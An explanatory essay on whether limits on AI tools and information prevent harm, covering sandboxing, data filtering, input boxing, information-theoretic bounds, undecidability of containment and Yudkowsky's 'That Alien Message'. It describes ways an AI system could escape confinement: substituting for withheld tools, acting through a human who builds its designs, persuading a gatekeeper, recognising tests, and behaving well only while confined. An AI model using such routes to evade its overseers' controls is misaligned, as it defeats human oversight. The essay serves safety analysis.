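# Whether limits on tools and information prevent harm from capable AI systems

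## What is limited, and what would show that a limit works

An access restriction is a limit on what an AI system learns, can observe or can act on. Developers use access restrictions to reduce the harm a system could do, alongside training it to behave well and monitoring what it does. The reasoning is that a system cannot misuse what it does not have. How far that holds for a highly capable system depends on how much it can infer or assemble from what it still has.

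### Three kinds of limit

The earliest limits are on what a system learns. A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict huge quantities of text. Developers can remove chosen subjects from that text beforehand, which researchers call pretraining data filtering. For example, a developer could remove everything about making explosives from the text used to train a homework helper.

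Other limits apply while the system runs. Some restrict what it can observe. For example, an email assistant may be able to read its user's calendar but not her bank statements. Others restrict what it can do, as when a shopping assistant can fill a basket but cannot pay. Developers limit a system's actions by withholding tools (anything beyond its own text that a model can use, such as a browser or laboratory equipment) or by running the system in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything outside.

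All three kinds are in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for shared filters that keep material such as bioweapon protocols out of training text. It also recommends "least privilege", a computer security rule that gives a system only the permissions its current task needs. One of its examples is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which works in an isolated environment with network access off by default and can edit files only in the active workspace.

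These kinds of limit depend on one another, though. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, describes a model that can't attack computer systems on its own. It may be able to if its instructions include the documentation for attack software, because models can use information they receive while running (in-context information). A filter on training text therefore achieves little if the model can find the same material through a search engine.

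### Capability, elicitation and propensity

Capability here means what a system can do under the best conditions anyone could arrange for it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this definition, in which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A system can have a capability without displaying it on a given day, just as a pianist without a piano still knows how to play.

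Elicitation means drawing out a system's capabilities through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Testers rarely do this perfectly, so a test usually shows less than the system could do if better elicited. This difference is called the elicitation gap. The testing organisation Apollo Research has observed that models which fail a task with no tools and no worked examples often succeed once testers provide a better set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, concludes that a claim about capability applies only to the configuration tested if it leaves out how the capability was elicited.

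Propensity is how likely a system is to attempt something it is able to do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model that usually refused to write offensive text. Users who got past its refusals showed that it was able to write such text.

Suppose a company runs an agent in a sandbox for six months and finds no harm in the logs. The agent may lack the capability to do harm. It may have the capability, but nobody supplied the prompts, tools or time needed to bring it out. It may be able to do harm but have no propensity to. Or the sandbox may have stopped it. The company needs to know which explanation is right before opening the sandbox. If the agent lacks the capability, opening the sandbox is safe until a stronger model replaces the agent, but if the sandbox prevented harm, opening it risks that harm.

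Telling these explanations apart requires deliberate comparisons. Some evaluators test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the trained refusals, so they don't mistake reluctance for inability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns that existing measures of propensity often fail to separate it from capability or refusal mechanisms when the test situations vary in difficulty. Regulators have begun to ask for this distinction too. According to CSET's summary, the European Union's code of practice requires providers to examine a model's propensities and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities.

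Good behaviour under a restriction is also weak evidence about behaviour without it. In the LessWrong post *Is keeping AI "in the box" during training enough?*, tgb (2021) asked why a system should ever misbehave after release if training in isolation had penalised every attempt at misbehaviour. One reply was that training responds only to what happens during training, so it cannot distinguish a system that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only while confined. The reply offers no data on how often the second kind of system arises, but it does show that good behaviour in confinement is not enough to infer good behaviour after release.

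### The claim in dispute

An access restriction prevents a harm only if the tool or information it withholds is necessary for that harm and the system cannot replace it with what is still available. This kind of replacement is called substitution.

Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a system such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but can find a calculator if it can browse the web. They distinguish what a system can do with the resources it has now (its contextual capabilities) from what it could do after using those resources to obtain others (its reachable capabilities). Much of the dispute over access restrictions concerns the difference between the two. An audit that lists only the tools a system has now will miss tools it could obtain, such as the calculator.

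Necessity is also hard to establish, because many harms can come about in more than one way, and a restriction that blocks one may leave the others open. A harm does not always require one outstanding ability that a developer could identify and remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them.

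A limit can also fail simply by not withholding what its designers meant it to. If a sandbox has a hole, engineers can look for it and close it. But substitution can defeat a sandbox that works perfectly, and better engineering of the same sandbox will not help in that case, so it matters which failure has occurred.

A restriction that doesn't prevent a harm may still delay it, reduce its size, or make causing it require more money, computing time or skill. A daily withdrawal limit, for example, reduces the loss from a stolen bank card but doesn't stop the theft. People who say that a limit "works" often mean one of these weaker effects, but evidence that a limit delays a harm doesn't show that it prevents it.

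### A harm with four ingredients

A small calculation shows how much turns on substitution. The numbers are invented. Imagine a harm that needs four things, say a piece of knowledge, a target, a tool and enough time, and suppose that each is available with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The harm succeeds when all four are present:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66, or 66%.

Suppose a developer now restricts the tool, and its availability falls to 0.1. The chance of harm becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. One well-placed limit has removed almost nine-tenths of the risk, even though the other three ingredients are as easy to get as before. This is the best case for access restrictions, which are appealing because a developer does not have to control everything.

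If the system replaces the missing tool half the time, the tool or an equivalent is available with probability 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55. The chance of harm then rises from 7% to 40%, which removes more than half the benefit of the restriction. A one-in-ten chance of substitution doubles the remaining risk to 14%, and a nine-in-ten chance leaves the restriction with no effect.

If the 7% chance applies independently to each attempt, ten attempts give a 53% chance of at least one success. But repeated attempts don't help if the tool is absent and stays absent. The same figure can therefore describe a delay or something close to prevention, depending on why the ingredient is missing. Treating the ingredients as independent also favors the developer, since a system capable enough to replace one can probably replace others.

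### Early work on confinement

The problem predates capable AI systems. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered how a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data can be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. He showed that forbidding the obvious routes is not enough. Even the bill for the program's work could carry information out, and restricting the bill's form would reduce the leak only to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely).

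Lampson wrote that total isolation, under which a program calls no other program, would be enough to confine it, but he called this rule "quite impractical". Weaker rules might be enough, but enforcing them could take a lot of resources, and a customer willing to accept some leakage could cap its rate instead. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. However, the program he considered was fixed code that did not learn and could not look for routes its author had not foreseen.

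In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed an "Oracle AI", a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions, and found that even this narrow design "presents considerable challenges". An Oracle's actions are severely limited, but its knowledge need not be. Later writers proposed input boxing, which restricts what a system can find out about the world. Bostrom and others came to recommend such controls only as a supplement to alignment, the effort to give a system the aims its makers intend.

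### Three positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that limits fail against a capable enough system. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a companion page to their book on superintelligence, they grant that a computer buried in concrete harms nobody, but it also cures no diseases. To get anything from the system, its owners must open a channel, and they want it to produce things that no human could. If the system can talk only to one person, Alice, and she builds what it describes without fully understanding it, the system can act in the physical world through her. In the terms used above, Alice is the substitute for the tools the developers withheld.

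Alice may follow instructions willingly, so the argument does not depend on manipulation, though many readers take it to be about that. Yudkowsky does report that he once played the AI in a private chat and talked a human gatekeeper into letting him out, but that was one person persuading another in a game. The argument does assume that Alice cannot check what she builds, which makes it less general than it looks. Some useful outputs can be checked, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify, or a yes-or-no answer that people can test before they rely on it. Much of the disagreement is about whether enough of the value of advanced AI comes in checkable form. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that developers will not confine their systems, because connected systems earn more. This could be true even if confinement worked.

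A second camp holds that limits are useful because they delay harm. The Singapore Consensus comes close to this view. It calls careful curation of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after a model's release, and cites an experiment in which filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning hazardous biology as methods applied after pretraining did. Filtering makes relearning harder but doesn't prevent it. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime, and the Consensus pairs prevention with work on resilience, such as faster repair of software flaws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The position weakens if the extra effort required falls quickly, or if nobody uses the time.

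The remaining objection, made by some alignment researchers, is that limits reduce a system's usefulness more than they improve safety. These researchers would rather use a slightly weaker model and let it do more than tightly restrict a very capable one. In their view, the danger comes mostly from capability, so removing internet access makes a model much less useful while reducing risk only slightly. The natural reply is that capability is not a single quantity, and some limits barely affect a system's usefulness. A system for designing batteries loses little if it knows nothing about computer security or its own overseers, and a calendar assistant needs no administrator rights. The objection is strongest when a limit removes what makes the system useful, which is often the case for general-purpose agents.

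### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematical results come closest to settling a question permanently. If a proof shows that a task requires at least a certain amount of information, no system can do it with less, however clever, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. When such a limit fails in a real deployment, it is usually because the deployment violates one of those assumptions. A thought experiment can show that nothing rules out a difficult inference, or expose a premise that everyone had taken for granted, but it cannot show how likely a system is to make that inference.

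Unlike the six-month log, experiments on models can compare the same system with and without a particular tool or piece of information. If a model does the forbidden thing without the withheld item, the item was not necessary. If it fails, the item may still be unnecessary, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst possible.

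History shows how far human intelligence can make up for missing information and poor equipment. People's successes are better evidence about a more capable system than their failures, which it might avoid unless the obstacle was physical, such as a shortage of materials that thought alone cannot fix. Recorded incidents, including several from 2026, show how capability and propensity interact with an actual restriction under ordinary conditions. But incidents are recorded because a limit failed or nearly failed. Nobody reports that a system lacked a password and nothing happened, so a failure rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents.

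## Mathematical limits on acting with little information

If a developer could limit what an AI system knows to a fixed number of bits, information theory would set a ceiling on what the system could do, however intelligent it was, but it is difficult to count those bits.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Imagine a dial with eight positions, all equally likely. Someone who can't see the dial needs three yes-or-no questions to find its position, since each good question halves the possibilities. The dial's entropy is therefore three bits. The general formula, which also covers possibilities that are not equally likely, is

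H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possibility and Σ means adding up over all of them. For the dial, each of the eight terms comes to 1/8 × 3, and they add up to 3. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because anyone who bets on heads is usually right.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A sensor that reports which half of the dial the pointer is in reduces the uncertainty from three bits to two, so it supplies one bit. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies about half a bit (1 − 0.47 = 0.53). A sensor that reports the weather in another city supplies no information about the dial, however much data it sends.

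### What one bit of observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how far a controller can reduce the entropy of the system it controls. They compared a blind controller, which acts the same way whatever state the system is in, with one that observes the system first. A hand brake is blind in this sense, and a thermostat is not. Their result is

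ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH(closed) is the entropy that the observing controller removes, ΔH(open) is the most that any blind controller could remove, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller C. Each bit that a controller gathers from a system therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could blind.

Suppose the controller can turn the dial by any number of clicks. Without a sensor it achieves nothing, because all eight positions remain equally likely after any turn. With the one-bit sensor, it can turn the dial back by four clicks if the pointer is in the upper half and otherwise leave it alone. The pointer is then certain to be in the lower half, which leaves four possibilities, or two bits of uncertainty. One bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty, the most the bound allows. The chance of leaving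 the dial at one chosen position has risen from one in eight to one in four. Making that certain would take two more bits of observation, whatever strategy the controller used.

In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd explain this by treating an observing controller as a collection of blind ones. Once the sensor reports "upper half", the controller is in the same position as a blind one facing four possibilities instead of eight. The report removes one bit of uncertainty, and the action that follows can remove no more than a blind action could. The bound is the sum of these two amounts.

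But the blind term can be large. Suppose the dial has a spring that returns the pointer to zero from any position when a button is pressed. A blind controller can then remove all three bits. Touchette and Lloyd remark that a controller needs no information if it can use dissipative actions, which drive many different states into one. Many destructive acts work this way. A command that overwrites a disk with zeros leaves it blank whatever it held before, and whoever runs the command doesn't need to know what was there. Other destructive acts, such as smashing a vase, increase entropy, and the bound doesn't restrict them. The bound limits precise steering, which many but not all harms require.

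Restrictions on observation are more effective in systems that keep producing new uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd applied their result to chaotic systems, in which small errors grow. If the range of possible states doubles at every step, a controller must gather at least one bit per step to keep its uncertainty from growing. A controller that starts with 20 bits of precision and then loses its sensors has none left after 20 steps. However, the bound covers a single action, and an AI agent usually acts many times. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) treats repeated actions as a separate case with its own results.

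### Input boxing

Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain used this mathematics to define input boxing precisely. An agent has I(T) bits of information about its surroundings at time T, and bringing about an outcome X requires I(X) bits. If I(T) is smaller than I(X), the agent cannot bring about X. The agent is boxed if this is true when X is the way of escaping that requires the least information.

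Mckernon and Shovelain's proposal assumes that the agent draws every possible conclusion from the information it has, which leaves only what it starts with and what it receives through its sensors to control. They admit that the sensors are hard to control in practice. A crude camera meant only for reading instructions, for example, may also pick up vibrations from nearby voices. They also suggest weaker versions, such as letting an agent act only on day-old information, which would limit it most in fast-moving settings like a stock market.

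### The password objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had asked the closely related question of whether N bits of observation can ever increase an agent's control over an outcome by more than N bits. He guessed not, then found a counterexample. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message but is protected by a random 50-bit password. An agent that doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. An agent that observes the password gets all million bits through, so 50 bits of observation increase its control by about a million bits.

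Touchette and Lloyd's theorem still holds when the right password wipes a million-bit disk. Its blind term is the best that a blind controller could do from any starting situation, including one where the password is already certain. That term alone is therefore a million bits, so a developer can't learn anything useful from the theorem about leaking the password.

Mckernon and Shovelain reply that a password is valuable only if the agent can follow up on it, and that input boxing restricts the follow-up too. This is right if the password opens a long message that the agent wants to read, because a cap on everything the agent takes in also limits how much of the message it can read. But in Wentworth's version the agent writes the message, so after learning the password it needs only a wide enough output channel and a million bits of its own to send. The reply can still cover this case, because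 Mckernon and Shovelain count prior knowledge as well as observation, but then a cap on the sensors is not enough.

One version of the limit holds even for locks. Suppose an agent that observes k bits can bring about some outcome with probability q. A blind agent could guess those k bits at random and act as if its guess were correct. The guess would be right with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the blind agent would succeed with probability at least q/2ᵏ. Observing k bits can therefore multiply an agent's chance of success by at most 2ᵏ. If a blind agent has at best a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing about an outcome, ten bits can raise that to at most about one in a million, and thirty bits may be enough to make it certain.

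The count must include everything the agent observes along the way, even refusals, so a cap on attempts also limits the agent's information. For example, a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. An agent with three attempts gets in 0.03% of the time, while an agent with unlimited attempts always gets in, because each "wrong PIN" message rules out one value.

Mckernon and Shovelain are right about a fixed outcome that an agent is very unlikely to bring about by acting blindly, provided that someone counts all the agent's information. Wentworth is right that there is no general limit on how much a leaked bit can unlock. Some readers objected that his example is artificial, since the natural world is not built like a lock and the lock's builder is mostly responsible for what a few bits can do. That objection is fair for chemistry or weather, but it is less reassuring for software agents,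 which work among passwords, access keys and administrator accounts that people have already set up to turn a few bits into a great deal of control.

### Counting bits in a real model

Some harms require very little information. About 33 bits are enough to single out any one of the world's roughly eight billion people, since log₂(8,000,000,000) is 32.9. Knowing that someone lives in a particular town of 8,000 people supplies about 20 bits. The day and month of birth add 8.5, and the person's sex adds one. These 29.5 bits leave about 11 candidates, so the year of birth will usually identify the person. The bits can be added only because these facts are roughly independent, whereas a postcode adds nothing for someone who already knows the street.

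Thirty-three bits is about four characters of text as computers normally store it. The customer in Lampson's 1973 paper might have accepted a leak of a few tens of bits through the bill as a minor defect, but that can be enough to identify a person.

Prior knowledge is a bigger problem for input boxing, because a model keeps what it learned in training even in a sealed room with no sensors. An ordinary novel has about half a million characters, which is about half a million bits on the common estimate that English carries one bit of new information per character. A language model trains on the equivalent of millions of novels. It retains only part of that information, but the amount it retains is still far above any plausible threshold for a dangerous act.

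Most of those bits are irrelevant to any given harm. Mckernon and Shovelain suggest withholding only the hazardous ones, and they concede that this gives up the guarantee. To do this, a developer has to know what the remaining information implies. Deleting the number 391 from a text does not hide it if the text still contains 17 and 23 and explains multiplication. In information theory, anything that follows from what the agent holds counts as information it already has, so the product has zero entropy for anyone who knows the factors. How much an agent could infer this way, and whether it could derive the laws of motion from a falling apple, is a matter for thought experiments.

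No one can compute the threshold for a real harm either. In principle, it is easy to show that a harm requires at most a certain amount of information, because one working set of instructions is enough. Showing that nothing shorter would work is much harder. Hasan (2026) uses a classic result about this in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a very short program prints it.

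If a reliable proof system could prove that a particular string's complexity is more than a billion bits, someone could write a short program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind, and then prints the string. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the proof that no program that short can print the string. So no fixed, reliable proof system can prove lower bounds on complexity beyond a certain size. If a harm's threshold is the length of the shortest instructions that would suffice, nobody can prove what the threshold is above that size. For small thresholds, the obstacle is that nobody has a complete enough description of the world to rule out every shorter set of instructions.

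Hasan's theorem does not support his further conclusion that no fixed checker can certify all compliant behaviour once the behaviour becomes complex enough. The theorem is about proving both that a behaviour complies with a policy and that its complexity is high, and the second requirement alone makes the proof impossible. A checker can confirm that a message is under 100 characters, or that a car stopped within 50 metres, without having to prove anything about complexity.

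### Checking for harm instead

A developer who can't calculate what a harm requires might instead inspect the system to decide whether it will do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can decide this for every program.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker. They could take any program T and build a new one that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so running the harm checker on it would reveal whether T finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

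To extend this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful action available. Under their strict definition, a containment strategy must stop the system when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise.

That last requirement matters most for access restrictions. A limit that blocks a thousand harmless actions along with one harmful action prevents the harm, even though it doesn't contain the system in this sense. Developers can block all network access without predicting which connections would be dangerous. The theorem rules out a perfect sorting of harmful from harmless behaviour, and access restrictions exist largely because developers can't do that sorting. The restrictions also make the system less useful. Alfonseca and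 colleagues also accept that approximate methods could bring the error rate of a harm checker close to zero, though never to zero.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, accepts the proof but disputes the conclusion that many press reports drew from it. Engineers can prove things about a particular program even though no method works for all programs, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. They can also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that a system may be predictable in principle and still surprise everyone in practice. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes a different argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, who used Rice's theorem, a generalisation of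 Turing's result, to argue that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Fox finds that Rice's theorem does not apply to the traits of machines in general, so it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has some of those traits.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard such questions become with busy beavers, very simple machines that do as much as possible before stopping, given their number of internal states. When they wrote, nobody had been able to show whether about 40 machines with five states ever stop. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled these cases in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They decided whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and proved with the proof assistant Coq that the longest-running one that halts does so after 47,176,870 steps. They therefore completely answered, for one finite class,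 a question that is undecidable in general. But the class was tiny, and the difficulty grows without limit as machines gain states.

### Proving that a particular system is safe

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests building systems out of parts with known properties. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input and always stops. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. This is impractical because even 300 bits, or fewer than 40 characters of text, allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to add a judge that replaces any unacceptable answer with a harmless one. The guarantee covers one answer at a time, and does not hold when the network runs in an open-ended loop, as agents do, unless something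 forces the loop to stop. It also requires a judge that can recognise an unacceptable answer, and building one is most of the original problem.

Real computers have finite memory, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that this helps very little, since a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states and n is in the billions. Testing leaves nearly all of these states unexamined. An attacker needs only one input that breaks the system, so a defender has to rule out every such input. A better search finds more flaws, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the system has none.

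A proof by invariant can show that a program is safe for all inputs and any number of steps, without anyone having to run it. An engineer finds a property that is true when the program starts, then shows that no step can make it false and that no violation can occur while it is true.

For a confined AI system, such a proof would naturally be about the sandbox. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the program inside, but they must show that every way out passes through the monitor. This is much easier, because a monitor can be short, fixed code, whereas a large model is neither short nor written by a person.

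Kang and Kim identify four risks that remain even after a successful safety proof. The program that checks the proof may have bugs. One release of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three such bugs that AI testing had exposed. The mathematical theory behind the proof may be inconsistent, although this is the least concerning of the four risks. The formal definition of safety may not match what people meant by it. Finally, the deployed system may differ from the model that engineers proved safe. For example, a program proved not to leak information may run on hardware that does.

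Access restrictions have an advantage over attempts to forbid harm directly because engineers can define them exactly. "This program never opens a network connection" has an exact meaning inside a computer, and engineers can hope to prove it. Nobody has written an equally exact definition of "this program never harms anyone". But a proof about network connections doesn't rule out harm by other routes. If the system passes its designs to someone like Alice, who builds them without understanding them, harm can still happen even if the proof is correct.

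## Thought experiments about inferring much from little

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a powerful mind needs very little data. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so the sequence is a string of bits. It stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

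Researchers find that the bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell, and that neighbouring cells tend to be alike, as they are in a picture. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid is either a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they were built on, the researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later, a second grid arrives that fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. A third grid, ten years after that, shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

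The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim beings running the human universe as a simulation. The humans escape their control within three of the senders' days, without the senders ever suspecting anything. In the analogy, the humans stand for the AI system and the stars for its narrow view of the world. The humans need more than inference to escape, however. The senders first give them a way to reply and then internet access, which lets them read the senders' physics papers. One sender also does physical work for them without understanding it, much as Alice does in Yudkowsky and Soares's later argument.

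### What the story claims

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. He writes that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass. General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, in which matter and energy curve space and time, and a falling object follows the straightest path available.

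Considering a hypothesis is much easier than favouring it over its rivals, and favouring it is easier than knowing enough to act on it. Solomonoff induction, the ideal Yudkowsky has in mind, makes considering a hypothesis almost trivial, because a Solomonoff reasoner starts with every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's initial credence. The reasoner then revises these credences according to how well each hypothesis predicts the data.

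Suppose, for illustration, that general relativity takes 100 bits more to write down than Newton's theory. The reasoner then starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in Newton's favour. If the two theories predict the same three frames, seeing those frames leaves the odds unchanged. General relativity was already on the reasoner's list of hypotheses before anyone switched the webcam on. The claim is therefore about what can be inferred from the apple only if "under direct consideration" means that the theory has enough credence to be worth the reasoner's attention, and that the frames helped to give it that credence.

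Some readers reply that general relativity may not be the longer theory. A mind as familiar with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry might find it the more natural of the two. This may be true, but the reasoner would then favor the theory because of mathematics it had done beforehand, and the apple would still have provided no evidence for it.

### The premises

The argument assumes that human inference is far from optimal. Yudkowsky points out that Riemann invented his geometry before Einstein had a use for it, and he thinks our own civilisation would get to general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame. He accepts that data limits what anyone can learn, since one more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But he compares people who take comfort in this limit to someone who hears that a supernova's power is finite and puts on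 a fire-resistant suit.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats human performance as the ceiling, but it doesn't show that any particular fact can be recovered from three frames. Even if the limit is far above human ability, the frames may contain no information about some questions. Similarly, the bound on control in the previous section can't be used to predict what a given agent will achieve.

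The argument also needs the laws of physics to be short. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy present. Each symbol takes a lot of mathematics to define, but the laws and all the definitions together would still need far fewer than the four million bits in one of the story's grids.

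However, a hypothesis has to predict pixels, so besides the laws it must describe a camera, a lens, a light source, a planet and an apple. This part of the description is probably much longer than the laws. An ideal reasoner might even prefer slightly wrong laws if they shortened the rest of the description.

The last premise, that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, counts against the conclusion here. "Everything on the screen accelerates downwards at the same rate" is shorter than Newton's theory or Einstein's, and it fits the frames just as well. Newton's theory is worth its extra length because it also explains the Moon and the tides, which are not in the video.

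### titotal's reply

The computational physicist titotal published the most detailed reply in 2023. In it, titotal argues against a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky wrote. The stronger claim is that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the reasoner's list, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. titotal reads Yudkowsky this way on the grounds that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the knowledge can be used to achieve anything.

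The reply concedes that two images of a slightly rotated apple might be enough to reveal that there are solid objects in three dimensions, because points near the middle of the apple move further across the image than points near its edge. It also concedes that a third frame adds information about acceleration. But additional frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20. A larger file doesn't necessarily contain more information about the question either, since a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is about as useful as one from a toy camera.

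The main objection is that many sets of laws fit the same frames. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force. Objects might have some invisible property, like electric charge, that draws them downwards. The camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, the reasoner would have to suppose that there is an object off-screen about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view.

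Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against Newton, because they don't visibly approach each other. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, titotal calculates a pull of about two trillionths of a newton. With no other forces acting, this would move each apple by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller because the calculation leaves out the division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with ten billion times as much force. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Webcam footage is very unlikely to capture such an experiment by chance.

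titotal's last point is that both of the pictures in the post, the apple and the grass, were computer graphics. The software that drew them contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's, so no reasoner could have found either law at work in them.

Some of this is too strong. Several readers answered that a reasoner that already suspects masses attract each other might well consider an off-screen planet, since it would hardly assume the universe ends at the edge of the picture. An inverse-square law is also a natural guess in three dimensions, because anything that spreads out evenly from a point thins out with the square of the distance. These answers make Newton's law a reasonable candidate, but they aren't evidence for it over a constant downward force.

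### The size of the effect

The decisive evidence for general relativity came from astronomy. Astronomers established from very long series of telescope observations that Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. They also confirmed, using photographs taken during an eclipse, that starlight grazing the Sun bends by less than a thousandth of a degree.

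The corresponding effect on an apple is easy to estimate. Near the surface of a planet, general relativity changes Newton's answer by a fraction of roughly gR/c², where g is the acceleration of a falling object, R is the planet's radius and c is the speed of light. For the Earth this is

9.8 × 6,400,000 / (300,000,000)² ≈ 0.0000000007,

or 7 parts in 10 billion. Over a fall of one metre, the difference is about 0.7 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. If a webcam's picture is 1,080 pixels high and shows two metres of the scene, each pixel covers nearly two millimetres, which is more than two million times larger than the effect. Careful averaging can locate an edge to within a small fraction of a pixel, but not a two-millionth of one. Three frames at the usual 30 per second also cover only the first two centimetres or so of a fall from rest, and over that distance the difference is smaller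 than an atom.

A perfect camera would not solve the problem either, because a slightly different mass for the Earth would change the apple's acceleration by the same amount, and a reasoner that has never seen the Earth has no independent figure for its mass. Newton's law is nearly as hard to detect. Gravity gets stronger closer to the Earth's centre, so the apple should speed up slightly more as it falls, but over one metre this adds only about 50 nanometres to the distance fallen.

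Relativity is invisible here even though, according to the theory, it is the reason the apple falls. *The Apple Falls the Slowest from the Tree*, an introduction for general readers, explains that near a small mass like the Earth, objects fall because time runs at different rates at different heights, and they move towards the region where it runs slower. The difference is so small that a clock one metre above another gains one second on it in about 300 million years. A video shows the fall but gives no sign that clocks at different heights run at different rates.

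By this calculation, the video of the apple gives no reason to favour general relativity over Newton's theory, but general relativity can still be considered because it makes the same predictions about the apple and so fits the video.

### How much one file contains

A single image may be a better place to look for information than the apple's motion. A programmer on the forum LessWrong argued that one contains much more information about the world than people assume, and that a patient person with a computer could extract a surprising amount of it without knowing any physics.

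Suppose the file has 1,572,864 bytes. The programmer would notice that the values nearly repeat every three bytes, and again every 1,024 groups of three, which suggests a grid of 1,024 by 512 points with three measurements at each. The programmer would then search for short programs that produce something similar. One candidate is a ray tracer, which follows straight lines from a viewpoint to simple shapes. A basic one takes a few dozen lines of code and requires geometry but no physics. A scene with a red ball, a green plane, a blue plane and a lamp would account for the picture better than flat patches of colour would. Any remaining mismatch could reveal the shape of the lens, or the slight colour fringes it produces, and so something about light.

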